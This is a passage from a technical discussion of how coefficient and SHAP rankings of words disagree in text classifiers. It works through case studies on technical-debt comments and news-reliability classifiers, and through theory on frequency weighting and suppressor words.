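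Sridharan and colleagues may have had other work in mind. Mäntylä and Rantala, who co-wrote both papers, also studied commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to their changes. In *Predicting technical debt from commit contents*, Rantala and Mäntylä (2020) used an L1-penalised logistic regression to select predictor words from five projects. They list a way to generate "generalizable predictor words" from several repositories among their contributions, which suggests that they had found words that did not generalise.

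### What the JMeter lists leave open

The JMeter experiment does not establish that SHAP avoids a problem of coefficients, because Sridharan and colleagues do not show the coefficient ranking of the same model. That ranking might have contained ten project-specific words or none. They could have reported it, since the model was a logistic regression and its coefficients were already available.

The count of project-specific words is also doubtful. "Nonjavadoc" looks much like "nonnls", and it appears in three of the lists, ranking fourth in the baseline. Both words come from the code editor Eclipse, which adds "(non-Javadoc)" above some functions and marks text that needs no translation with "NON-NLS". Removing the punctuation leaves "nonjavadoc" and "nonnls". At least one of them appears in every list except ADASYN's.

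Neither word is unique to JMeter, because other teams also use Eclipse. Comments in Columba, another of the ten projects, also contain "nonjavadoc". The words would still be project-specific if they predicted shortcuts only in JMeter, but nobody can tell that from the words alone. The same is true of "helper", "encoding" and "disconnected", which are ordinary English words but might rank highly because of some feature of JMeter's code. Finding out would require checking how each word relates to the label in the other nine projects.

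The lists also change considerably with the training method. The baseline shares eight of its ten words with COST, but only three with SMOTE and two with ADASYN. "Nonnls" is sixth in SMOTE's list but absent from the baseline's. Yet the five balanced versions have similar F1 scores, between 0.79 and 0.82. The number of project-specific words in a list of only ten is a very unstable measure of how SHAP ranks words.

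Finally, the cleaning removed stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), which might otherwise have taken many of the top places, as they did in the news study below. The lists look sensible partly because of what Sridharan and colleagues removed before training.

### How a project name earns its weight

Data from a single project is also poorly suited to testing for this problem. In pooled data, a word can predict the label merely by revealing which project a comment comes from. This can't happen when all comments come from one project, since a word that occurs in every JMeter comment doesn't help distinguish the ones that admit shortcuts.

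ArgoUML shows how large the effect could be. Its share of admitted shortcuts is unusually high at 24%, compared with 7.1% for the other nine projects combined. On the log-odds scale, these shares are −1.15 and −2.57. If a word occurred in every ArgoUML comment and nowhere else, its coefficient in an unpenalised logistic regression with no other words would be the difference, 1.42. A word that occurred in a random 1% of ArgoUML's comments and nowhere else would get about 1.11 in a model of its own. Both words would get these coefficients even though neither is associated with shortcuts within ArgoUML.

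| | Word in all ArgoUML comments | Word in 1% of ArgoUML comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all 34,424 comments | 13.7% | 0.14% |
| Coefficient | 1.42 | 1.11 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.34 | 0.003 |

The coefficients are similar, but the SHAP scores differ by a factor of about 110. The first word would rank almost level with "todo", which scored 0.36 in the running example, and the second would be far down the list. Both words predict the label only by identifying the project, so their ranks differ almost entirely because of their frequency.

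A project-specific word can still be useful within a single project. If one developer signs comments with a username and often admits shortcuts in them, the username helps predict those admissions. Like the project name in the running example, such a word can rank much higher within its own project than in a pooled collection because it is more common in that project.

Sridharan and colleagues applied SHAP only to the JMeter model. Their cross-project classifiers would have made a better test because each was trained on nine projects, so a word could gain weight by indicating which project a text came from.

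### Outlet names in a news classifier

*Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, 2022) compares the two rankings on one model, a classifier that separates reliable from unreliable news. The data came from NELA-GT-2019, a collection of 1.12 million articles published by 260 news outlets in 2019. Each article has the label of its outlet, which is based on ratings from seven fact-checking sites. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising the outlet without learning anything about reliability.

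To measure this, Bašić and colleagues built two sets of articles, each split evenly between reliable and unreliable articles, with 10,000 for training. In the first, they divided the articles into training and test data at random, so the same outlets appeared in both. In the second, no outlet appeared in both. Logistic regression classified 83.75% of the test articles correctly in the first set and 74.48% in the second. The accuracy of DistilBERT, a small language model, fell further, from 91.3% to 75.4%. Both models had evidently relied on traits of particular outlets, although both still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing.

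The logistic regression used TF-IDF values for 30,000 terms, which were single words and phrases of two or three words. Bašić and colleagues deliberately kept the stop words. They ranked the terms of the model from the random split by coefficient and by mean absolute SHAP. The overlap between the two rankings was highest in the top 17, where they shared ten terms (58.82%). Beyond the top 46, it settled between 35% and 40%. The two top fifties shared 18 terms. Two random selections of fifty from 30,000 terms would share 0.08 terms on average, so the rankings are clearly related, even though most of their top fifty terms differ.

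Most outlet names were in the coefficient list only. Here are some of the terms on which the rankings differ:

| Term | Rank by coefficient | Rank by mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| tass | 3 | 30 |
| ap | 7 | below 50 |
| natural news | 9 | below 50 |
| breitbart | 30 | below 50 |
| cnn | 43 | below 50 |
| had | 67 | top 50 |
| in | 179 | top 50 |
| was | 557 | top 50 |
| the | 6,557 | top 50 |

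Of the 32 terms that only SHAP placed in the top fifty, 20 were function words (mainly grammatical words such as "in" and "the") or combinations of them. Bašić and colleagues concluded that SHAP misses the bias towards outlets, highlights many irrelevant features, and might not be suitable for text.

### Why "the" rises and "tass" falls

Frequency weighting can explain both findings. This is an inference, because Bašić and colleagues published the ranks but not how often each term occurs or how much its values vary.

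An outlet's name occurs mostly in its own articles, which would make up about 0.4% of the collection if the 260 sources had published equally often. "The" occurs in practically every article. If the features recorded only whether a word was present, its SHAP score would be near zero, since the factor 2p(1 − p) is zero when p is 1. But the classifier used TF-IDF values, which also depend on how often a word occurs in each article. By default, the software that Bašić and colleagues used adds 1 to the logarithm in TF-IDF, so a word that occurs in every article gets a multiplier of about 1 instead of 0. An article of several hundred words may contain "the" 25 times or more, which gives the word a large value that varies from article to article.

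Suppose that "tass" occurs in 1% of the articles, with a value of 0.16 each time. "The" averages 0.27 and typically lies 0.06 above or below that. Suppose also that the coefficients are 10 for "tass" and 0.6 for "the":

| | "tass" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Size of coefficient | 10 | 0.6 |
| Mean absolute deviation of the value | 0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| Typical size of SHAP value in an article with "tass" | 1.58 | 0.036 |

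"The" has a slightly larger average effect than "tass", although in articles that contain "tass", the effect of "tass" is more than 40 times that of "the". These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the published ranks, where the only outlet name that stayed in the SHAP top fifty is the one with the largest coefficient.

The SHAP library's default limit of 100 background documents may have lowered the names further. A word in 0.4% of articles is missing from about two thirds of samples of that size, and when it is missing, it gets only about half its score. To test the whole explanation directly, one could multiply each coefficient by the mean absolute deviation of its term and compare the resulting ranking with the SHAP ranking.

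On this explanation, the outlet names disappeared because Bašić and colleagues averaged over thousands of articles that don't contain them, not because SHAP missed them. An analyst looking at individual articles from TASS, the Russian state news agency, would probably find "tass" near the top. A reader of the averaged list would still have overlooked the bias, so the warning from Bašić and colleagues is useful to anyone who audits classifiers with such lists, even if they blame the wrong step.

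Some traces of the outlets did stay in the SHAP ranking. Among the terms in both top fifties, "apos" ranks highest by either score. It is probably left over from "&apos;", a code that some web pages use for an apostrophe, and would then mark articles from particular sites. "Read more", most likely the text of a link, has the second-largest coefficient and is also in both lists. Both lists also include "mr", which some newspapers put before a man's surname and others omit. If these readings are right, common signs of an outlet stayed in the SHAP ranking while the rarer names dropped out, as frequency weighting predicts.

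### Are coefficients a gold standard?

Bašić and colleagues treat the coefficients as a "gold standard" of feature importance and judge SHAP by its agreement with them. Coefficients are exact, but they depend on the unit of each feature. With the values above, one unit is nearly four times the average value of "the" and more than six times the value of "tass" where it occurs. Ranking by coefficient therefore compares the effects of changes that are not found in any article, and it does not account for how often a term occurs.

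That doesn't make the SHAP ranking the better standard. The two scores measure different things about the same model, so their disagreement cannot show that either is wrong. The coefficients were better at revealing outlet names here because they do not penalise rarity, but for the same reason they would also rank a rare misspelling highly if it had a large weight.

Both lists also split a single outlet's influence among several terms. "Cnsnews" and "cnsnews com" have adjacent coefficient ranks, 23 and 24, and "natural" and "natural news" are both in the top fifty. "Tass the" is 44th, although every article that contains it also contains "tass". Adding up the contributions of all terms that name one outlet would show its influence better than either published ranking.

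The function words may not be irrelevant, either. Bašić and colleagues found that the classifiers partly learn the style of outlets, and they cite an earlier warning by Bozarth and Budak that such classifiers can memorise a site's identity or writing style even without the outlet names. Researchers who study authorship have long used function words as markers of style, so the SHAP list may still contain the bias towards outlets in a less recognisable form. For example, "had" and "was" could reflect one outlet's habit of writing in the past tense. The lists alone can't show whether they do, but a small coefficient on "the" doesn't rule out an effect of outlet style, because so many articles contain the word so often.

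The fall in accuracy of nine percentage points shows that the model used something about the outlets that did not transfer to new ones. Names, leftover web code and style could each have caused part of the fall, so it isn't evidence for one list over another either. Measuring the part due to names would require retraining the model without them.

### Can one word favor both classes?

Bašić and colleagues also object that, in several cases, the same word contributed most towards "reliable" in one article and towards "unreliable" in another. They call this impossible and take it as a sign that SHAP explanations are unreliable.

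A word that is present in a text can still have a SHAP value with the opposite sign to its coefficient if its feature value is below average, as with "great" in a long film review. This is expected for common words. The SHAP value for "the", for example, has opposite signs in articles that use it more than average and articles that use it less.

A rare word can also support one class when present and the other when absent, but its absence usually has little effect. With the values assumed earlier, the absence of "tass" shifts an article by only 0.016 in the opposite direction, about a hundredth of the word's effect when present. It would be suspicious if a rare name ranked first for both classes. It would also be suspicious if a word had the same TF-IDF value in two articles but SHAP values of opposite sign, because no linear model can produce that on the log-odds scale with fixed background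 data. Bašić and colleagues do not report either pattern.

Their objection does show how easily readers misunderstand these values. "The word *the* counts towards reliable" describes the amount of *the* in one article compared with the average, but people naturally read it as a statement about the word itself.

### How much vocabulary do projects share?

The danger from project-specific words depends on how much useful vocabulary projects share, and evidence on technical debt suggests they share a good deal. In *Identifying Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Tracking Systems using Machine Learning*, Li, Soliman and Avgeriou (2022) labelled 23,180 pieces of text from the issue trackers of seven projects. Issue trackers are websites where developers report and discuss problems. They trained a neural network to detect technical debt that developers admit to, then extracted the top 20 keywords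 for each project. They counted nine keywords that appear in at least four of the seven lists, including "leak", "confusing" and "unnecessary".

None of the seven lists contains a project's name. "Todo", which leads all six JMeter lists, appears in only one of the seven, probably because programmers write it in code and rarely in discussions. A word can therefore be general across projects but specific to one kind of document.

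The network also transferred fairly well to new projects. Its F1 score was 0.691 when Li and colleagues mixed all projects in training and testing, and 0.652 when they tested it on a project left out of training, with results ranging from 0.561 for Gerrit to 0.709 for Impala. Transfer was worse between the study's two issue trackers, Jira (used by five projects) and Google's Monorail (used by Chromium and Gerrit). A network trained only on Chromium and Gerrit scored 16.3% lower on the Jira projects than one also trained on other Jira projects.

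Part of that loss comes from less training data, since the two Google projects supplied only 6,247 of the 23,180 texts. But in a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that 3,400 texts were enough for 90% of the best score and 7,800 for 95%. The smaller training set might explain a loss of 5% to 10%, and differences between the two groups of projects probably explain much of the rest. Developers in the Google projects also shared fewer keywords with developers in the other projects. Li and colleagues think this may be because many Apache developers, whose projects use Jira, work on several Apache projects.

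Results for code comments are similar. Sridharan and colleagues' logistic regression with SMOTE had an average F1 score of 0.748 within projects and 0.700 on projects absent from training, so most of what it learned evidently applied to other projects. Keeping duplicate comments in the data raised the score of their boosted-tree classifiers within projects from 0.753 to 0.828, but lowered it across projects from 0.726 to 0.701. When developers copy a comment many times within one project, a classifier learns that project's wording, and the copies can appear in both the training and the test data.

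Some project-specific words are related to shortcuts. Ren, Xing and colleagues, in *Neural Network-based Detection of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2019), list "project uniqueness" among the traits that make comments admitting shortcuts hard to classify. For example, developers of the text editor JEdit tend to use words like "wtf" and "nasty" in these comments, while developers elsewhere may not. "Wtf" would be of little use to a classifier in a project whose developers don't write it, but in JEdit it is a real sign of a shortcut, unlike a class name that happens to occur in a project with many shortcuts. A ranking cannot distinguish these two kinds of word by frequency or coefficient.

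Rantala and colleagues' five-repository rule identifies words in general use by counting the repositories that contain them. Mean absolute SHAP instead gives weight to the number of comments that contain a word, so the two methods can disagree completely. A class name in 2,000 comments of a single project fails the rule but counts as a common word under mean absolute SHAP. "Kludge", used once in each of 20 projects, passes the rule but falls to the bottom of the SHAP ranking. The rule would also discard "wtf" if only JEdit's developers used it, so it suits a list meant for other projects better than one meant to explain a classifier for JEdit.

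## How closely do the rankings agree in practice?

In published comparisons, agreement between rankings ranges from almost none to almost complete. Much of this spread comes from study design. Studies differ in whether they compare two methods on one model or one method on two models, whether they look at single documents or a whole collection, and whether they score the full ranking or only the top few features. Two lists of top features typically share some features but not all.

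### Top words within a document

Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, compared coefficients, LIME and SHAP on three text classification tasks. Two tasks were judging whether a text was positive, using 12,000 Yelp reviews for one and single sentences from a standard sentiment benchmark (SST) for the other. The third was telling genuine TripAdvisor reviews from invented ones. For each task, they trained five classifiers: a linear support vector machine (SVM) with an L1 penalty, another with an L2 penalty, XGBoost, and two neural networks, one of which was BERT. Linear SVMs have one coefficient per word, like logistic regression, but fit the coefficients by a different rule.

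For each classifier, Lai and colleagues ranked the words of a document by LIME, by SHAP and by a built-in score. The built-in score was the size of the coefficient for the SVMs and the average gain per split for XGBoost. For the neural networks it was attention, the weight that a network puts on each word when it combines them. They measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of words in both lists divided by the number in either.

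They print the top ten words for one favorable review of a burrito restaurant. Counting the shared words gives these similarities:

| Two top-ten lists | Shared words | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SVM coefficients and LIME on the SVM | 5 | 0.33 |
| XGBoost gain and LIME on XGBoost | 9 | 0.82 |
| SVM coefficients and XGBoost gain | 6 | 0.43 |
| LIME on the SVM and LIME on XGBoost | 7 | 0.54 |
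| SVM coefficients and BERT attention | 1 | 0.05 |

"Fresh", "quick", "favorite", "always" and "even" appear in all four SVM and XGBoost lists. The top ten words by SVM coefficient also include "sauce", "seating" and "park", while the LIME list for the same SVM includes "the", "be" and "and".

The averages over all documents follow a similar pattern. The two SVMs had the most similar built-in lists. With every method, the lists for the SVMs and XGBoost were more similar to each other than to those for the neural networks. LIME's lists differed less between models than the built-in lists did, probably because LIME uses only a model's outputs.

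LIME and SHAP did not reliably agree with each other more than with the built-in scores, although Lai and colleagues had expected them to because both explain a prediction as a sum of word contributions. The order of the three pairs by similarity changed with the task and the model. For the SVMs, part of the reason may be that the two methods explained different outputs. An SVM gives a yes-or-no decision and no probability, so Lai and colleagues had LIME treat each decision as a probability of 0.999 or 0.001. The linear version of SHAP normally explains the score behind the decision, and deleting a word can change that score considerably without changing the decision.

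Similarity was not much higher for the top one or two words than for longer lists, even though the researchers had expected the methods to agree at least on the most important words. In SST, similarity mostly rose as the lists grew. Chance accounts for some of that rise. In a sentence of 20 different words, two randomly chosen words match 5% of the time, while two random top-five lists have an average similarity of 0.15. Chance also helps explain why longer documents usually had less similar lists, but it can't explain why the SVM and one of the neural networks did not consistently choose more similar words when they predicted the same label.

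### Why comparisons within documents miss the frequency effect

These results are weak evidence of whether two global lists would agree, because Lai and colleagues ranked only the words present in each document. Their coefficient list for a document is the global coefficient list with the absent words removed, so a word's document frequency hardly affects the comparison.

In the linear example, the SHAP values for a comment that contains the project name, "todo" and "during" have the same order as the coefficients. The project name falls to last place only when the SHAP values are averaged over all comments, because most comments don't contain it. Coefficients and SHAP values can therefore rank words identically within every document and still produce global rankings as different as those for the news classifier.

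Within a document, SHAP values and coefficients can rank words differently because the words have different TF-IDF values. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026) describes the SHAP values of its SVM sentiment classifier as each word's TF-IDF value multiplied by its coefficient, which corresponds to using an empty document as the baseline. Under that definition, only differences in TF-IDF values could make the two rankings of a review's words differ.

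An analyst can also reduce the effect of word frequency on a global list. *TopEx* (2023) sums each word's absolute Shapley values over a collection and multiplies the sum by an adjustable weight. One setting of the weight removes the frequency effect, which should bring the global list closer to what a reader sees in individual documents.

### Other comparisons on text

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found less agreement on text than on tables of data. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure is strict because it counts a word only if both methods put it in exactly the same position, so two lists of the same ten words could score zero if one were shifted by a single place. Rank correlations were higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 between KernelSHAP and the others.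 KernelSHAP estimates its values from a sample of word groups, so sampling error may have lowered its agreement with the other methods.

*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports a much higher correlation, 0.8, between the LIME and SHAP scores of words in Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank. But this correlation is between the scores themselves, not their ranks, so a few words with very large scores under both methods can produce it even if the methods rank the remaining words differently.

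*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) is the closest recent parallel to comparing coefficients with SHAP. It uses sentences from SST, but its features are patterns of activity that a second network (a sparse autoencoder) extracts from inside a language model, rather than words. Over 116 features, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. The weights of a probe, a small classifier trained on these features, had a correlation of at most 0.04 with any of the three methods. A weight doesn't reflect how often or how strongly its feature is active, so something like the frequency effect could contribute to this low correlation, but the experiment does not isolate it.

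Two methods can both work correctly even when their rankings agree poorly. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail (such as words or parts of words), and then comparing their value functions. The SVM comparison between LIME and SHAP would probably fail the first check.

High agreement between the rankings doesn't show that the methods are correct. *Order in the Court* (2021) questions whether agreement is a suitable test of explanations, and cites earlier work in which both LIME and SHAP tended to rank first a word that had no influence on the prediction.

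### High correlations with different top lists

How closely rankings agree depends on the measure. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the global SHAP rankings of 47 features across different models that classify freight shipments, and found correlations of 0.83 to 0.98. The rankings mostly matched in giving the majority of features little importance. The models' top-five lists had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.44, or about three shared features out of five, and the least similar pair shared one.

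Which model was most stable under retraining also depended on the measure. Over all 47 features, the linear model was the most stable, with an average correlation of 0.917, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree ensembles. But the tree ensembles kept their top five features most consistently. Features with almost no importance had changed places in the trees' rankings, which lowered the correlation without affecting the top features a reader would look at. This problem should be worse in a text classifier, where thousands of words may have almost no importance.

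Overlap between top lists doesn't measure whether they rank features in the same order. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. But LIME's first feature was eleventh in the SHAP ranking, and their top-three lists shared only one feature.

Rankings agree even less for single documents. In the 20 Newsgroups experiment, Caraker and colleagues found that the top three words were unstable in 91% of documents, even though the retrained models had nearly the same global ranking of words.

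### Software defect classifiers

Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers*, tested whether researchers can swap one importance score for another. Their classifiers use code metrics, such as the number of lines, rather than words to predict which parts of a program contain defects. After removing strongly correlated metrics, they had 6 to 13 left in each of 18 datasets.

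One study tested the coefficients of a logistic regression and found a strong link between social-network metrics and software defects. A later study used a score that works for any classifier and found the link negligible. Readers could not tell whether the data or the scores caused the disagreement. Rajbahadur and colleagues surveyed 29 software engineering studies and found that only four gave a reason for their choice of score.

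One study compared SHAP and permutation importance with each classifier's built-in score. For random forests and XGBoost, the rankings agreed strongly, with a median Kendall's τ above 0.6. For penalised logistic regression, SHAP and the built-in score usually put the same metric first, but the median τ was at most 0.3, and the top-three lists typically had a Jaccard similarity between 0.25 and 0.5. SHAP and permutation importance agreed strongly with each other almost everywhere.

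Rajbahadur and colleagues describe the built-in score for logistic regression as the t-statistic, a coefficient divided by its standard error, so the result is not, on that description, a comparison of SHAP with raw coefficients. In ordinary linear regression with uncorrelated features, the t-statistic is proportional to the coefficient times the feature's standard deviation, which should give nearly the same order as mean absolute SHAP for bell-shaped features. The weak agreement is therefore surprising. Penalised regression has no standard t-statistic, so the software may have returned the coefficients instead. The ranking would then depend on the units of the metrics, which are very different for a count of lines and a ratio.

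Rajbahadur and colleagues attribute the disagreement to interactions between features. They simulated data in which five features had purely additive effects with weights of 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 0.5, and six others were noise. All the methods found the same top three. They then added three products of the first three features, each with a weight of 1. SHAP and permutation importance still agreed with each other, but the classifiers' built-in scores no longer had a top feature common to all of them.

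Interactions could plausibly cause disagreement, but this simulation is weak evidence that they do. The three products contribute less than 1% of the variance of the simulated signal, so they seem unlikely to change a ranking in which the first feature has twice the weight of the second. The measure is also strict, since the overlap for the top feature falls to zero if just one of the five classifiers ranks a different feature first.

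In the real data, SHAP and the built-in scores agreed more after Rajbahadur and colleagues applied a feature-selection method meant to remove interactions. Part of the improvement may come from having fewer features, which makes top-three lists overlap more by chance. Two random top-three lists have an average similarity of 0.15 with 13 features and 0.37 with six.

### Linear and tree models that make the same predictions

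The same attribution method can rank words differently depending on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares the SHAP values of linear and tree models on cases where they predict the same class. Its theorem states that if the true relationship contains an interaction between features, SHAP values from two tree models will agree more closely than those from a tree and a linear model, and that more data will not close this gap.

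In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature, but in a tree model it can also depend on other features, as it did for "good" and "not". With more data, the tree models get closer to the true relationship, and so to each other, while the linear model still can't represent the interaction between features.

The last step requires assumptions that the theorem doesn't make. Two trees can predict the same classes but have different scores, and even trees with identical scores can have different path-dependent SHAP values.

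Thackshanaramana also states that the gap is zero if there are no interactions. This is reasonable for words recorded only as present or absent, because any additive effect of such a word is linear. It fails for numerical features, because if both high and low values of a feature raise the risk, a tree can use that feature while a linear model may give it a coefficient near zero.

To measure the gap, Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, and kept the test cases on which all five predicted the same class (68% on average). This gave 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models:

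| Pair of models | Average rank correlation of SHAP values |
|---|---|
| Two boosted ensembles | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random forest and a boosted ensemble | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Logistic regression and a tree ensemble | 0.40 to 0.43 |

Agreement averaged 0.676 for pairs of tree models and 0.415 for a tree model paired with a linear one. In 88% of the tree–linear pairs, the two models' top-three lists differed in at least one feature. Six kinds of linear model agreed well with one another, at 0.79 on average.

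A further experiment used identical training data for each pair of models. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression had 0.369. Thackshanaramana treats this as the clearest evidence that the type of model causes the disagreement. But a correlation of exactly 1 suggests that the seed had no effect and the experiment compared a model with itself. The correlations of about 0.6 between random forests and boosted trees are a better guide to how much two tree models differ.

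The SHAP calculation also differed between the model types, with exact TreeSHAP values for the tree models and KernelSHAP estimates from 1,000 samples for the logistic regression. The linear formula would have given exact values for the regression's log-odds with very little computation. Any difference in value function, output scale or sampling error would lower the agreement between trees and the linear model without affecting the agreement between trees. With LIME, which treats all the models alike, the gap was 0.078 on five of the datasets, compared with 0.261 for SHAP on all 24. Some of that reduction is expected, since LIME fits a linear model to every model it explains.

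In CNAE-9, one of two datasets with word features, 61% of the pairs had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 12% in a dataset of banknotes that has four features to CNAE-9's 856. Thackshanaramana attributes this to dense interactions between words. Another possible explanation is that the correlation depends mainly on how the models order hundreds of unimportant words. Most of the 856 words are absent from any given document. A linear model gives each absent word a small SHAP value of −βμ, while a tree ensemble gives exactly zero to every word it never uses. KernelSHAP also estimated the 856 values from only 1,000 samples.

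All of this concerns single predictions. A tree and a linear model can disagree about the few reviews that contain "not good" and still produce nearly the same global word ranking, as in the example where each word occurred in 10% of the reviews.

### Do people find the explanations useful?

Two explanations can name different words and still both help a reader. In *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues*, Ledel and Herbold (2022) planned to have people rate LIME and SHAP directly, and published their hypotheses before collecting any ratings. The classifier was a neural language model that decides whether a report in a software project's issue tracker describes a bug. Ledel and Herbold expected each rater to need 33 to 66 working days.

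Three researchers then rated the SHAP and LIME explanations of 3,090 reports. They scored each explanation +1, 0 or −1 on each of four criteria: whether the marked words relate to the prediction, are unambiguous, fit together, and give insight into how the model works. The median total was 2.67 out of 4 for SHAP and 2.0 for LIME.

SHAP's advantage came mainly from the questions about ambiguity and context. The version of SHAP in the study could mark phrases such as "the connection might change", while LIME marked single words such as "connection". The ratings for insight were almost the same. For a request to support encrypted ZIP files, SHAP marked a whole passage and LIME marked scattered words, including "Better", "support" and "useful". The raters found both explanations insightful.

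The raters often disagreed, and one rater's scores showed no difference between LIME and SHAP. The raters could also recognise SHAP by its phrases, so the comparison was not blind. Explanations of wrong predictions got lower ratings than explanations of correct ones, but most still got positive ratings, and about a fifth averaged above 3. The ratings measure how sensible an explanation looks to a reader, not whether the marked words changed the model's output. SHAP's lead in these ratings would probably not carry over to a bag-of-words classifier, where both methods can mark only single words.

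## When do the scores rank words wrongly even if computed exactly?

A word unrelated to the label can have a large coefficient and a large SHAP value because a model may use it to correct for another word's ambiguity. This can happen in both linear and tree classifiers. In tree classifiers, SHAP can also give a higher rank within a single comment to a word that could not have changed the prediction than to words that could, and a word with a SHAP value of zero can still have an effect. These problems follow from the definitions of the scores, so more data or more precise computation would not remove them.

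### Words that correct other words

Suppose the programmers of a to-do list program write "todo" to admit a shortcut and "todo list" to refer to the product. Each comment has a 10% chance of admitting a shortcut and, independently, a 10% chance of mentioning the product. "List" is then unrelated to the label, because comments that contain it are as likely to admit a shortcut as comments that don't.

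The count of "todo" mixes the two uses. Subtracting the count of "list" leaves exactly the shortcuts, so the best model has a coefficient of 1 for "todo" and −1 for "list". "List" is a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the label that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. Most importance scores give it credit:

| Score | "todo" | "list" |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 1 | −1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, interventional | 0.324 | 0.180 |
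| Mean absolute SHAP, observational | 0.162 | 0.045 |
| Shapley share of R², with retraining | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Covariance with the model's score | 0.09 | 0 |

Observational SHAP takes correlations into account, but it still gives "list" some credit. In the comment "refresh the todo list", adding "list" first does not change the expected score, because "list" is unrelated to shortcuts. Adding "todo" first raises the expected score to 0.5, because "todo" is equally likely to mean a shortcut or the product. Adding "list" then lowers it to 0. The attribution for "list" is the average of its two contributions, 0 and −0.5, which is −0.25. In a comment with a genuine "todo" and no "list", the absence of "list" gets +0.25.

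Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive such results for many explanation methods, building on examples by Haufe and colleagues (2014). In the simplest version, a model has to recover a signal s from two features, s + n and n, where s and n are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The best model subtracts the second feature from the first. Interventional SHAP gives the second feature −n. For observational SHAP, the expected score is (s + n)/2 if only the first feature is known and 0 if only the second is known, so the second feature gets

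$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\,(0-0)+\tfrac12\left(s-\frac{s+n}{2}\right)=\frac{s-n}{4}$$

The second feature contains no trace of s, yet its SHAP value depends on s.

A suppressor can even have the largest coefficient. In Wilming and colleagues' two-feature model, the ratio of the two coefficients depends on the features' noise levels, and the suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice the other. Much of this difference comes from the features' units. Mean absolute interventional SHAP, which corrects for units, can never rank the suppressor first in that model, because the suppressor only cancels noise that is already part of the other feature. With more features, it can rank the suppressor first. Suppose three features each contain the signal, the same shared noise and some noise of their own. The best model gives each of them a third of the weight and subtracts the shared noise in full. If the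 signal and all the noise terms have the same variance, the suppressor's mean absolute SHAP is about 1.7 times that of each informative feature.

Wilming and colleagues find that permutation importance, LIME and counterfactual explanations (the smallest changes to an input that would alter the decision) also attribute importance to the suppressor. A few methods, including Haufe and colleagues' activation pattern, give it exactly zero. The activation pattern replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, as in the last row of the table. However, it also gives nonzero scores to words the model ignores if they are correlated with words the model uses.

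Whether the credit for "list" is a mistake depends on the reader's question. Wilming and colleagues call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so by their definition any credit for "list" is wrong. But without "list", the model's R² falls from 1 to 0.5. "List" also has a conditional association with the label, since it helps predict the label once "todo" is known. The ranking misleads someone who takes the coefficient of −1 to mean that comments about lists admit fewer shortcuts.

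Names of projects and news outlets can play the same role. In a classifier trained on many projects, the name of the to-do list program could get a negative coefficient because "todo" is weaker evidence in that project. The name would then correct a bias rather than create one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes this point about sensitive attributes, which a model may use only to remove related variation from other features. So an outlet's name near the top of a list is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model classifies articles by their outlet.

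Nobody knows how common strong suppressors are in text. Wilming and colleagues do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly unrelated to the label, and their derivations cover only a linear problem with two features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same behavior in simulations but concludes that the practical effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. Text does offer many candidates, because words often have several meanings and a neighboring word can show which one applies.

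### Words that could not have changed the prediction

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, judge SHAP by a standard from logic. A set of features guarantees a prediction if holding those features at their current values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. An abductive explanation is a set that gives this guarantee and would lose it if any feature were removed. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

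Their main example has four yes-or-no features, which can stand for four words. A classifier flags a comment (score 1) if it contains exactly one of "todo", "fixme" and "hack" and does not contain "resolved". It does not flag a comment with none of the four words. The absence of the three keywords guarantees this result whether or not "resolved" is present, so "resolved" is irrelevant. Adding any one keyword would get the comment flagged.

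If each word occurs independently in half of all comments, SHAP gives the irrelevant word "resolved" the largest score, 0.172, and each keyword −0.120. This happens because SHAP also counts the orders in which "resolved" comes before the keywords. At that point a flag is still possible, and learning that "resolved" is absent makes a flag more likely.

The result depends heavily on how common the words are. If each occurs in 10% of comments, the same calculation gives "resolved" 0.013 and each keyword −0.077. The irrelevant word still gets some credit, but it now ranks last.

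Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four such features on each of the 16 possible inputs. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in 10% of all function-input pairs, and an irrelevant feature had the largest score in only 0.16% of them. Most of these functions look nothing like a trained text classifier, so these percentages don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

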